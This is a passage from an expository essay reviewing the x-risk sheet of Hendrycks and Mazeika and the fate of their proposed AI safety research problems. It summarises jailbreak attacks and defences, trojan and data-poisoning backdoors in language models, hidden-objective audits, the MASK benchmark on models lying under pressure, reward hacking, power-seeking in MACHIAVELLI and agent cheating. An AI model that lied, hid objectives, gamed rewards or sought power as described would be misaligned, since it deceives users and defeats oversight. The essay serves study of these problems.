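The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, on which authors had to say whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The 2024 and 2025 checklists kept a similar question, and NeurIPS rejected papers submitted without a checklist. But authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason. This is weaker than Hecht and his co-authors' proposal, because an author can comply without discussing any harm.

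The accompanying guidance gave disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and loss of privacy as examples of harm. The examples did not include extinction, so authors could answer conscientiously without considering it.

### The fifteen questions

The x-risk sheet deals directly with extinction and other permanent catastrophes. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it for safety researchers to attach to their papers. Eight of its fifteen questions concern the work's long-term impact on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for further comments.

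Authors answer seven of the questions in words. They explain how the work should reduce existential risk (question 1), which hazards it affects directly (2) and which contributing factors it affects indirectly, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features (3). They describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial (4). They then argue that the work improves safety more than general capabilities (9), play devil's advocate by naming a way in which it could hasten general capabilities or existential risk (10), and add any remaining points (15).

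The other eight questions have boxes, and a tick generally counts against the work.

| Question | Authors tick the box if | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend heavily on training settings | Plausible ideas are plentiful, and an untested one is worth little on average |
| 6. Problem difficulty | No practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people | A future human-level AI might make the work obsolete |
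| 7. Human unreliability | The approach depends strongly on hand-made features, expert supervision or reliable people | People make mistakes, and hand-built methods tend to lose to ones that learn |
| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach costs a lot in capabilities or economic value | Companies may not use it unless regulations make them |
| 11. General tasks | The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study | It may have a capabilities externality |
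| 12. General goals | The work helps research towards any of 19 broad goals "or similar capabilities" | It may have a capabilities externality |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | The skill may be little more than general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | Researchers can make progress on safety without this |

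A method that makes a model much less capable gets a tick at question 8, and one that makes it much more capable gets ticks at some of questions 11 to 14, so the sheet favours methods that have little effect on capabilities. It has no total score, and several completed sheets include a note that no single answer settles whether the work reduces existential risk.

### A completed sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several example sheets, including one for a well-known paper by other researchers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker can make a program mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The paper's method, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit and trains the network to label the altered photograph correctly.

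The link to existential risk, under question 1, is an analogy. A powerful AI system with a faulty measure of what people want resembles an attacker who can see inside the program, because it will find behaviour that exploits every flaw in the measure. Training objectives to withstand attacks would leave such a system fewer flaws to exploit. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that limits on pixel changes may be irrelevant to objectives, but they expect the general method to carry over if somebody finds a suitable way to measure how far apart two cases are.

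The other written answers on long-term impact are short. The direct effects include less proxy misspecification. The indirect effects include defence in depth and a better safety culture, because the paper gave researchers a score to compete on. The scenario for question 4 is an AI system with significant power over human lives that finds a way to score well without doing what people want.

They tick boxes 6 and 8. They don't explain box 6, but tiny changes to pixels hardly fool people, so a program would have little room to do better than people do. Box 8 reflects the drawbacks of adversarial training, which makes a program less accurate on ordinary pictures, slows training and is harder to implement. Most image classifiers in real use do without it.

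In their answer to question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika count the same loss of accuracy in the method's favour. They conclude that the method improves the safety-capabilities balance because it makes the program more robust while lowering its accuracy. This follows from how they define the balance, but they give no figures for the robustness gained or the accuracy lost, and a company would need both to decide whether to use the method.

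They answer question 10 by reporting that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They leave boxes 11 and 12 empty because that improvement was a one-off with limited potential and was not part of the paper.

The case for the paper's relevance to existential risk depends almost entirely on the analogy under question 1. The sheet states the analogy in a few sentences that critics can attack, which is better than leaving readers to guess why a paper about altered photographs might matter for human survival. But Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet after the method had become a standard baseline, so their example is a good guide to filling in the form but doesn't show how well authors can foresee the effects of work they have just finished.

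### Authors grading themselves

Nobody has to check the answers, so the sheet depends on authors being candid about their own work, and some are. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a method for training language models on human feedback that is much easier to implement than RLHF. Its sheet acknowledges that this could spread the technique beyond the large laboratories, increase the hype about chatbots and speed up investment in them. Christiano and his critic argued about the same kinds of effect in the case of ChatGPT. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialists' feedback, accepts that better models of what people want may add to other capabilities.

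Other sheets make claims that are hard to test. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that AI forecasts could help political leaders settle questions of fact, which would lower the risk of conflict and so slow the weaponisation of AI. Each step is possible, but the sheet doesn't require evidence that leaders would believe the forecasts or that better forecasts prevent wars. Question 3 encourages this sort of reasoning about indirect benefits.

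*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) goes further and claims to address existential risk directly, by clarifying what any real solution would need, including how nations, organisations and individuals fit together. Clarifying a problem may help whoever solves it, but that is an indirect effect, so a reviewer could have asked for the answer to be moved from question 2, on direct effects, to question 3, on indirect ones.

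Authors may also see only one use for their work. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) introduces data for predicting people's emotional responses to videos. Its sheet presents such predictions as a way to stop AI from pursuing poor stand-ins for wellbeing, such as watch time. A video company could use the same predictions to choose clips that keep people watching.

More modest claims are easier to assess. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes looking for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can tell whether the answers are right. Its sheet attributes all of the reduction in risk to detecting unsafe systems and explicitly endorses no way of designing safe ones. It also acknowledges that people wrote most of the tests. *HarmBench* (2024), on automated attacks that probe a model's refusals for weaknesses, gives a scenario in which terrorists use AI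 for a biological attack. The scenario starts from evidence that systems of the time might already help people slightly with such weapons, so a reader can at least check the starting point.

Two of the sheets give reasonable arguments on the safety-capabilities balance. *Representation Engineering* (2023) argues that its method only nudges the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying model fixed, so it doesn't broadly improve general capabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) points out that unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a model, takes capabilities away. Both claims can be checked by running ordinary capability tests before and after applying the method.

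The sheet doesn't require those measurements, although the two-step test in the main text of *X-Risk Analysis* does. For question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask only for "a sketch, overview, or case", and say a simple way to answer is to argue that the work improves safety without an appreciable externality. Researchers would find it much harder to avoid the question if they had to report two numbers.

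### The box that almost everyone should tick

Question 12 is the weakest on the sheet. It lists 19 goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency, classification, helpfulness, informativeness and executing clear instructions. Authors should tick the box if their work improves any of these or makes research towards them easier. Most work on language models would qualify. For example, a filter that recognises dangerous requests is a classifier, and a method that stops a model from refusing harmless requests makes it more helpful.

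Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't apply the question literally. Another of their examples is for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a paper they had co-written, which introduces 25 text adventure games with labels showing which actions are immoral. The team had altered a popular software library to generate text more efficiently so that they could run their experiments in a reasonable time. Under question 10, they state that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Question 12 lists efficiency, but they leave the box empty, explaining that other tools already gave similar speed-ups and that the change was a minor part of the work.

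The authors' judgement is sensible, since a small speed-up that people could get elsewhere hardly brings dangerous AI closer. But the question doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count, so each author has to decide. A strict author may tick the box for a trivial effect while a lenient one leaves it empty for a large effect, and a reader comparing the two sheets would wrongly conclude that the strict author's work has the larger effect. Asking how large the effect is, and whether it would have happened anyway, would fix much of this.

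A larger limitation is that the sheet is for safety papers. A team that has found a way to make models far better at planning has no reason to fill one in, although its work may affect existential risk more than any of the papers above. Hecht's proposal and the NeurIPS rules apply to both safety research and research that makes models more capable.

### Who used the sheet

At least nine papers posted between June 2022 and March 2024 include a completed sheet, not counting the examples in *X-Risk Analysis*. Hendrycks co-authored five of them.

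| Year | Papers that Hendrycks co-wrote | Papers by other teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*; *How Would The Viewer Feel?* | *The Expertise Problem* |
| 2023 | *Representation Engineering* | *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*; *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*; *SuperHF* |
| 2024 | *HarmBench*; *The WMDP Benchmark* | None found |

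The count of nine is a minimum, because authors put the sheet in an appendix under varying headings and a search for particular wordings misses some of them. For the same reason, the lack of any known sheet after March 2024 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the practice faded. Even if the true number is several times larger, it is tiny compared with the thousands of papers that NeurIPS alone accepts each year.

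The count also can't show whether the sheet changed anyone's research. If a team dropped a project because it disliked its own answer to question 10, that might be the sheet's greatest success, but the count would miss it because the team would have published nothing.

The format of these sheets almost certainly came from Hendrycks and Mazeika, because the papers either credit them for it or follow it question by question. Prize money may have encouraged some of the early sheets. The announcement for the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, and another $50,000 for the best papers. *The Expertise Problem* appeared in November 2022 and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* in January 2023. Those dates are consistent with the prize having had an influence,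 but they don't show that either team wrote its sheet for the money.

Unlike the sheet, the prize required entrants to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies for reducing it, and someone other than the authors decided whether they had done so adequately.

### System cards

The risk reporting that spread among AI companies covers models rather than papers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes how OpenAI attacks its own models to find weaknesses, runs other safety evaluations, and produces a "system card" that gives the level of risk under the company's safety framework. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and its report on safeguards has a similar purpose.

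A system card can include evidence from tests on a finished model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* notes that reading models' written reasoning during tests had revealed new instances of reward hacking. Someone filling in an x-risk sheet in advance might predict that a training method could encourage cheating, but couldn't know whether it did.

The company still assesses its own work. It has far more money at stake than a researcher writing a paper, and it can choose which tests to run and how much to publish.

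System cards also don't address how researchers write about new techniques, which is what Hecht and his co-authors most wanted to change. A company that used the method in *SuperHF* could report how its own model behaved. But it would have no reason to report that an easier training method had drawn more investors and competitors into the field, because that effect comes from everyone who uses the method.

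It is uncertain whether ARCHES or *X-Risk Analysis* encouraged companies to publish system cards. The format can't have come from the x-risk sheet, because OpenAI released a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, two months before *X-Risk Analysis* came out. ARCHES is older, but its side-effect sections are short discussions of research areas and contain no tests of particular models. Companies have had other reasons to publish system cards, including customers' interest in how a model behaves and, more recently, legal requirements.

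## The research problems they proposed and what became of them

An x-risk sheet is of little use to researchers who haven't yet chosen what to study, so Hendrycks and Mazeika described twelve research problems for them in another appendix of *X-Risk Analysis*. They wanted problems that researchers could study through experiments and, with some care, without making models much more capable.

They gave each problem one to three points for importance (how much risk good progress would remove), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same scale in 2021. One point for neglectedness meant that a problem was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and one point for tractability meant that even a large effort probably wouldn't achieve much yet.

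| Problem | Aim | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand deliberate attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Notice new or unexpected hazards | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | Convey how sure a model is | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | Understand a model's inner workings | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans | Find hidden behaviour in a model | 3 | 2 | 2 |
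| Honest AI | Make models assert only what they hold true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion | Stop models gaining needless power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | Make models act ethically | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification | Use AI for research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefence | Use machine learning against cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Improving epistemics | Help political leaders judge and forecast | 2 | 3 | 2 |
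| Cooperative AI | Make failures of cooperation rarer | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve problems have the top mark for importance, so anyone choosing among them has to rely mostly on the other two columns. One of these, neglectedness, depends on how broadly one defines a field. In the post explaining the ratings, Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that few researchers worked on cooperative AI. A commenter replied that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone.

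The 2021 list also had twelve problems, and five carried over to 2022 with little change: adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, value clarification, cyberdefence and better decisions by leaders. Transparency, power aversion and cooperative AI got their own entries in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika separated honesty and calibration, which had shared an entry in 2021. They also merged two problems, learning what people value and acting on it, into moral decision-making.

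The later list omitted robustness to rare, extreme events and the avoidance of unintended consequences. Proxy gaming, in which a system exploits a faulty measure of what people want, became a reason to work on other problems. The 2021 entry on hidden functionality had covered trojans and dangerous abilities that appear unexpectedly, but only trojans got their own entry in the later list.

### Adversarial robustness: from pixels to language models

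In 2022 most research on adversarial robustness still dealt with tiny changes to photographs, and progress was slow. According to Hendrycks and his co-author, no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits. They wanted researchers to study larger and less predictable attacks, because an AI system exploiting another model's judgement wouldn't be limited to tiny changes.

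They also noted that attacks on text were weaker than attacks on images and often didn't use gradients, the calculations that show which small change to an input will do the most damage. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which used gradients from openly available models to find strings of text that made a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the team couldn't see, with success rates of up to 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

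The following year, *HarmBench* tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. This fits the 2022 claim that greater general capability barely improves robustness.

Companies have since made progress by putting filters around the model. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters trained on artificial examples cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Companies can adopt filters more easily than adversarial training because filters don't change the model's own abilities.

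*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs for four leading models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal method of defeating Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but it did defeat Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure shows whether developers are following the 2022 advice to make attacks more expensive. However, an organised group could easily afford $14,000, and someone may find a cheaper attack that FAR.AI didn't try.

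Good defences haven't spread to every model. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a test of 31 ways to get round a model's safeguards. Higher scores mean stronger defences, and only 40% of the models scored above 80, while 20% scored below 60.

The lists had some direct influence here. *HarmBench* includes an x-risk sheet, and Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 list, also co-wrote the 2023 attack paper. The release of ChatGPT probably mattered more, because it gave a huge number of people a model to attack and companies a commercial reason to defend it. The tests above concern people who misuse a model, whereas the 2022 argument for working on the problem was mainly about one AI system exploiting another.

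### Trojans: planting hidden behaviour and finding it

A model with a trojan behaves normally unless its input contains a secret trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a face recognition system that controls a building's door and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such behaviour by editing the model or by adding a few doctored examples to its training data.

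Trojans are relevant to existential risk because a model containing one resembles a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Hendrycks and Mazeika called trojans a "microcosm" of that problem. The main objection, also given in the 2022 post, is that behaviour a model developed by itself might be hidden quite differently from behaviour a researcher put there.

Researchers had worked on trojans for about five years by then, mostly in image classifiers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and others ran a trojan detection contest at NeurIPS 2022. Hubinger and colleagues brought the subject to language models with an experiment on models that misbehaved after a certain date.

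Detecting that behaviour proved easier than removing it. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the models' internal activity as they answered "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether they were doing something dangerous. The team used the difference between the two recordings to build a simple detector, known as a probe. It detected when the models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The team warned, as in the 2022 objection, that the training which planted the behaviour might also have made it unusually easy to detect.

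Planting a trojan also looks easier than many people had assumed. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 doctored training documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the larger ones had trained on more than 20 times as much text. If this holds for the biggest models, attackers won't need more documents as training data grows. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a trigger for sabotage might need many more documents.

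Little of the later work on language models can be credited to the lists. Hubinger's interest in models that hide their goals goes back at least to a 2019 paper, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, so in his case at least some of the influence went from his work to their list.

### Transparency: a low rating and a large field

Transparency research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it the highest rating for importance and the lowest for neglectedness and tractability. They rated value clarification and cooperative AI just as low for tractability, but considered both more neglected.

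Hendrycks and his co-author had several reasons for the low rating:

- The US defence research agency DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field, and they saw nothing solid to show for it.
- The field had no agreed measure of success, though measurement drives progress in machine learning.
- Models had become steadily harder to understand as they improved.
- Even if someone labelled each of a model's millions of neurons, people still might not understand the whole.
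- The field had missed its own targets, such as using its tools to find a special function that another person had implanted.

Researchers later met that last target, at least once. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed would get high scores from the models that rate answers, including things users would not like. Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to discover it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams also relied on searching the training data, so the result doesn't show that transparency tools alone would have been enough.

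The tools had improved a great deal. In 2024 another Anthropic team, led by Adly Templeton, broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million "features", many of which matched recognisable ideas. When the team strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) then traced how features combine to produce an answer, and found that a model writing verse chose a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it. They said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

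This is far more than one would expect from the 2022 rating, but some of the pessimism has held up. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted tools that let a person predict how a model would behave without testing it, and explaining a quarter of the prompts falls well short of that. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that a popular way of finding features did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave the method lower priority.

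The post also criticized most researchers for building up from small mechanisms instead of looking for general patterns first. Hendrycks later helped to write a paper that starts with general patterns, *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*. Its basic method is to give a model contrasting instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, and record the difference in the model's internal activity. Researchers can then look for the same pattern elsewhere, or strengthen it to change what the model does.

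*Representation Engineering* includes an x-risk sheet, which clearly links it to the 2022 paper. The rest of the field mostly grew independently of that paper's list. Chris Olah and others had started the work on small mechanisms years earlier, and a researcher who followed the list's ratings would have chosen other work. Critch's 2020 scores were a better guide to this subject.

### Honest AI: from reading beliefs to the MASK benchmark

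Hendrycks and Mazeika described two tasks under honest AI: working out what a model holds to be true, perhaps from its internal activity, and making the model say only that. Success would make it harder for a model to hide a plan until people could no longer stop it.

They cited an early attempt at the first task by Collin Burns and colleagues (2022). Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, the method looks for a pattern in the model's activity that gives the two opposite values, without using labels for which statements are true. Across six models, it was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many patterns unrelated to truth also give opposite values to a statement and its negation, so the method may find one of those instead.

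Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a way to test honesty using only a model's answers. Mazeika and Hendrycks were both on the team. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. Each one concerns a checkable fact, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test works as follows:

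1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Separately, the testers ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model turns each answer into a definite value, and a program compares what the model said under pressure with its belief.

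If a model's statement differs from its belief, the model has lied, even if the belief was mistaken. A model that states a false belief is inaccurate but honest. This distinction separates honesty from knowledge, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to do in 2022.

The team tested 30 models and listed results for ten. Of those ten, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27%.

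Two checks suggest that the method mostly measures what it should. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. The team also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). Greater capability therefore can't explain a good MASK score, so the benchmark fits the *Safetywashing* argument well. But the negative correlation may partly result from the scoring, because a model that answers inconsistently is counted as having no belief and so can't be scored as lying, and larger models answered consistently more often.

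It is also unclear how closely these lies resemble the ones that worried people in 2022. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. In another, someone asks it for misinformation. A model that complies is too obedient, which is dangerous if a fraudster is using it, but this differs from deceiving people for its own ends. Hendrycks and his co-author had criticised earlier research for goading models into lying in contrived situations. The MASK team wrote its prompts by hand and avoided made-up company names and obvious fiction, which partly addresses this criticism.

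A forum post also called *The MASK Benchmark* explains that a model can get a perfect score by evading every question, and that the test doesn't measure lies of omission. Companies that report the score should therefore also report how often the model gave a straight answer.

Ren and colleagues tested two ways to make two small Llama 2 models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Training the models' internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, a technique from *Representation Engineering*, raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither method came close to stopping the models from lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* also changes a model's internal activity and uses MASK to measure the result.

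Developers of new models have been slower to use the benchmark. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about a student project, says that only a few of the newer leading models came with a reported score.

The MASK paper cites the 2021 list as an early call for research on honesty, along with a paper published that year on truthful AI by Owain Evans and colleagues. It doesn't cite *X-Risk Analysis*, although two of the MASK authors wrote that paper. Of the six problems followed here, honest AI is still one of the easiest to trace from the lists to a widely used result, because the same people proposed the problem and built the test.

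### Power aversion: the MACHIAVELLI benchmark

A power-averse model would avoid gaining more money, access or influence than its task requires. In 2022 Hendrycks and his co-author, Thomas Woodside, knew of only a handful of people working on this, including themselves. The two were developing penalties for gaining power and ways to estimate how much power a model had.

The main product was the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of April 2023, by Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Woodside. It has 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, in which the player chooses between written options. GPT-4 labelled the scenes for behaviour such as gaining power, harming others and deceiving them, so researchers can compare how many points an agent wins with how badly it behaves.

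Agents trained only to win points tended to behave worse. Telling a language model to act morally, or steering it away from harmful choices, improved its behaviour but often lowered its score. Pan and colleagues concluded that agents could be both competent and moral, though none of their methods fully removed the trade-off.

The games make it easy to study thousands of decisions about power, but they are fiction. A player who seizes the throne in a story about a usurper is following the plot, and a model that does the same may behave quite differently if given a real company's passwords. The MASK test excludes clearly fictional settings because they may not elicit real deception.

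The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, still uses MACHIAVELLI in an index of risky behaviour, together with MASK and tests of overconfidence and resistance to attack. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 33.6. The average is a poor measure of power-seeking, since a model could do badly on MACHIAVELLI's games and make up for it on the other tests.

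Developers have found it easier to limit a model's access than to change its goals. Access limits, such as those OpenAI tightened after the attack on Hugging Face, work whatever the model's goals are, as long as the model can't get round them. Training for power aversion would add a second safeguard. The obstacle, as predicted in the 2022 post, is that such models might be worth less to customers, especially armies.

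### Cyberdefence: keeping defence apart from attack

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cyberdefence the highest mark for tractability. They argued that stolen AI systems could spread widely, that hackers could misuse safe ones, and that large cyberattacks could push countries towards war. They asked for research that would be hard to weaponise, such as intrusion detection programs, and ruled out automated penetration testers, which break into systems to find their weaknesses.

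The line between defensive and offensive work was unclear from the start. The 2021 list suggested using machine learning to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and the 2022 post gave this as an example of current work. Attackers want the same information about flaws that defenders need to fix them.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, showed that the problem was tractable and that defence is hard to separate from attack. Teams built systems that searched widely used software for flaws and repaired them without human help. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average.

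An attacker could use such a system to find flaws without repairing them. Defenders have some advantages, because they can search their own code before releasing it and have the right to change it. But a repair protects people only once they install it, and many organisations take months to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers cybersecurity and other subjects, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models are getting better at software work in general, so a rule against building offensive tools does little once ordinary models can write them. The parts of the 2022 request that have held up best are detecting intruders and installing patches faster, which are still clearly defensive.

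Neither list contributed much to this field's growth. DARPA had already held a contest for automated security systems in 2016, and software companies had their own reasons to want fewer flaws.

### Problems that faded or changed form

Some of the other problems disappeared even from their authors' own work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, a catalogue of the Center's publications that also includes Hendrycks's earlier papers, has no entry labelled anomaly detection after 2019. Anomalies are easy to define for an image classifier, which has fixed categories, but harder to define for a language model, which people can ask about almost anything. The aim survives in monitors that check AI agents for suspicious actions. Nobody was working on value clarification in 2022, and the catalogue contains no project to build an AI moral philosopher, though it has several on models' values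 and moral reasoning. Forecasting did better as research than as help for leaders. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 list, worked on a 2024 system that came close to a crowd of human forecasters, with an error of 0.179 compared with their 0.149 (lower is better), but this doesn't show that any political leader made a better decision. The catalogue's only entry on forecasting dates from June 2022.

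### How the ratings compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check the marks for importance, because they concern disasters that haven't happened. The marks for neglectedness described the field in 2022 and were bound to go out of date. Hendrycks and his co-author correctly expected honest AI to attract more people soon, because it was easy to explain to machine learning researchers.

The marks for tractability are closer to forecasts, and their record is mixed. Cyberdefence's three points proved justified, and nothing so far contradicts the one point given to value clarification. The transparency rating was clearly wrong. It was based on how little the field had achieved with the money already spent, which would have been a good guide if the methods had stayed the same. Honest AI and power aversion both received two points, but honesty now has a test that other researchers build on, while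 work on power aversion still relies on games from 2023. Part of the reason may be that testing for a lie takes only a question and an answer, whereas testing for power-seeking requires an environment where there is power to gain.

### What the list left out

Tests for dangerous abilities became central to AI safety even though the 2022 list didn't include them. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had urged large research groups to scan models for hazardous abilities, keep a growing set of tests for such abilities, and find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models. *The WMDP Benchmark* did much of this in 2024 by providing an unlearning method and 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also includes an x-risk sheet, so the 2022 paper still influenced it.

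Governments and companies had other reasons to start testing. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 because they bear on national security and public safety, and company safety policies depend on knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. By 2026, outsiders were grading companies on such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers.

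Proxy gaming, which lost its entry in 2022, has also returned as a research problem. On 28 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, which gives AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories and chances to cheat, such as by finding hidden answers or copying another agent's work. Models in 2022 seldom worked alone long enough to have such chances.

The remaining gap is supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Amodei and colleagues had included a version of this problem in 2016, and the 2021 list mentioned checking claims that people can't easily verify. Hendrycks and Mazeika may have left it out because of their rule about capabilities, since a method that gets more correct answers out of a model is hard to distinguish from one that makes it more useful. The *Safetywashing* results later lent that worry some support.

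Other researchers built on proposals from OpenAI in 2018. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. At OpenAI, Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model and close to the level of GPT-3.5.

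In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the result. Developers will not have that advantage when they supervise a system on work that nobody can check, and a deceptive system may argue or learn differently from an honest one.

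## How machine learning researchers responded and how the field grew

Much progress on any of these problems depended on more researchers choosing to work on them. Critch, Krueger, Hendrycks and Mazeika were mostly writing for people who already had careers in AI, and Hendrycks thought that talk of extinction would put many of them off. Just after ChatGPT's release, two researchers published some evidence on whether he was right.

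### Which introductions researchers liked

In December 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, and Collin Burns, who had also worked on the early method for detecting what a model represents as true, reported a pilot study. They paid randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to go through eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the introductions, with ties where ratings were close.

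| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, a talk on what researchers think of AI risk | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
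| Paul Christiano, a talk on alignment research | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joseph Carlsmith, a talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6= | 8 |

The participants preferred authors such as Steinhardt and Schulman, who had already been writing for people like them. People who already worried about AI favoured the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith.

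The participants' comments partly explain this. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see evidence from experiments. They disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fear, and asked for realistic rather than speculative writing. Hendrycks had assumed much the same about readers of the 2021 paper.

With so few participants, small differences between the ratings mean little. Gates had made one of the eight introductions and was paying the people who rated it, though they criticised it freely. Everyone had the same suggested reading order, so an early piece may have influenced how people reacted to the later ones. Respect for an author may also have mattered more than the writing. One reader of the study suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status was important but didn't expect to have the money or the access to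 test it.

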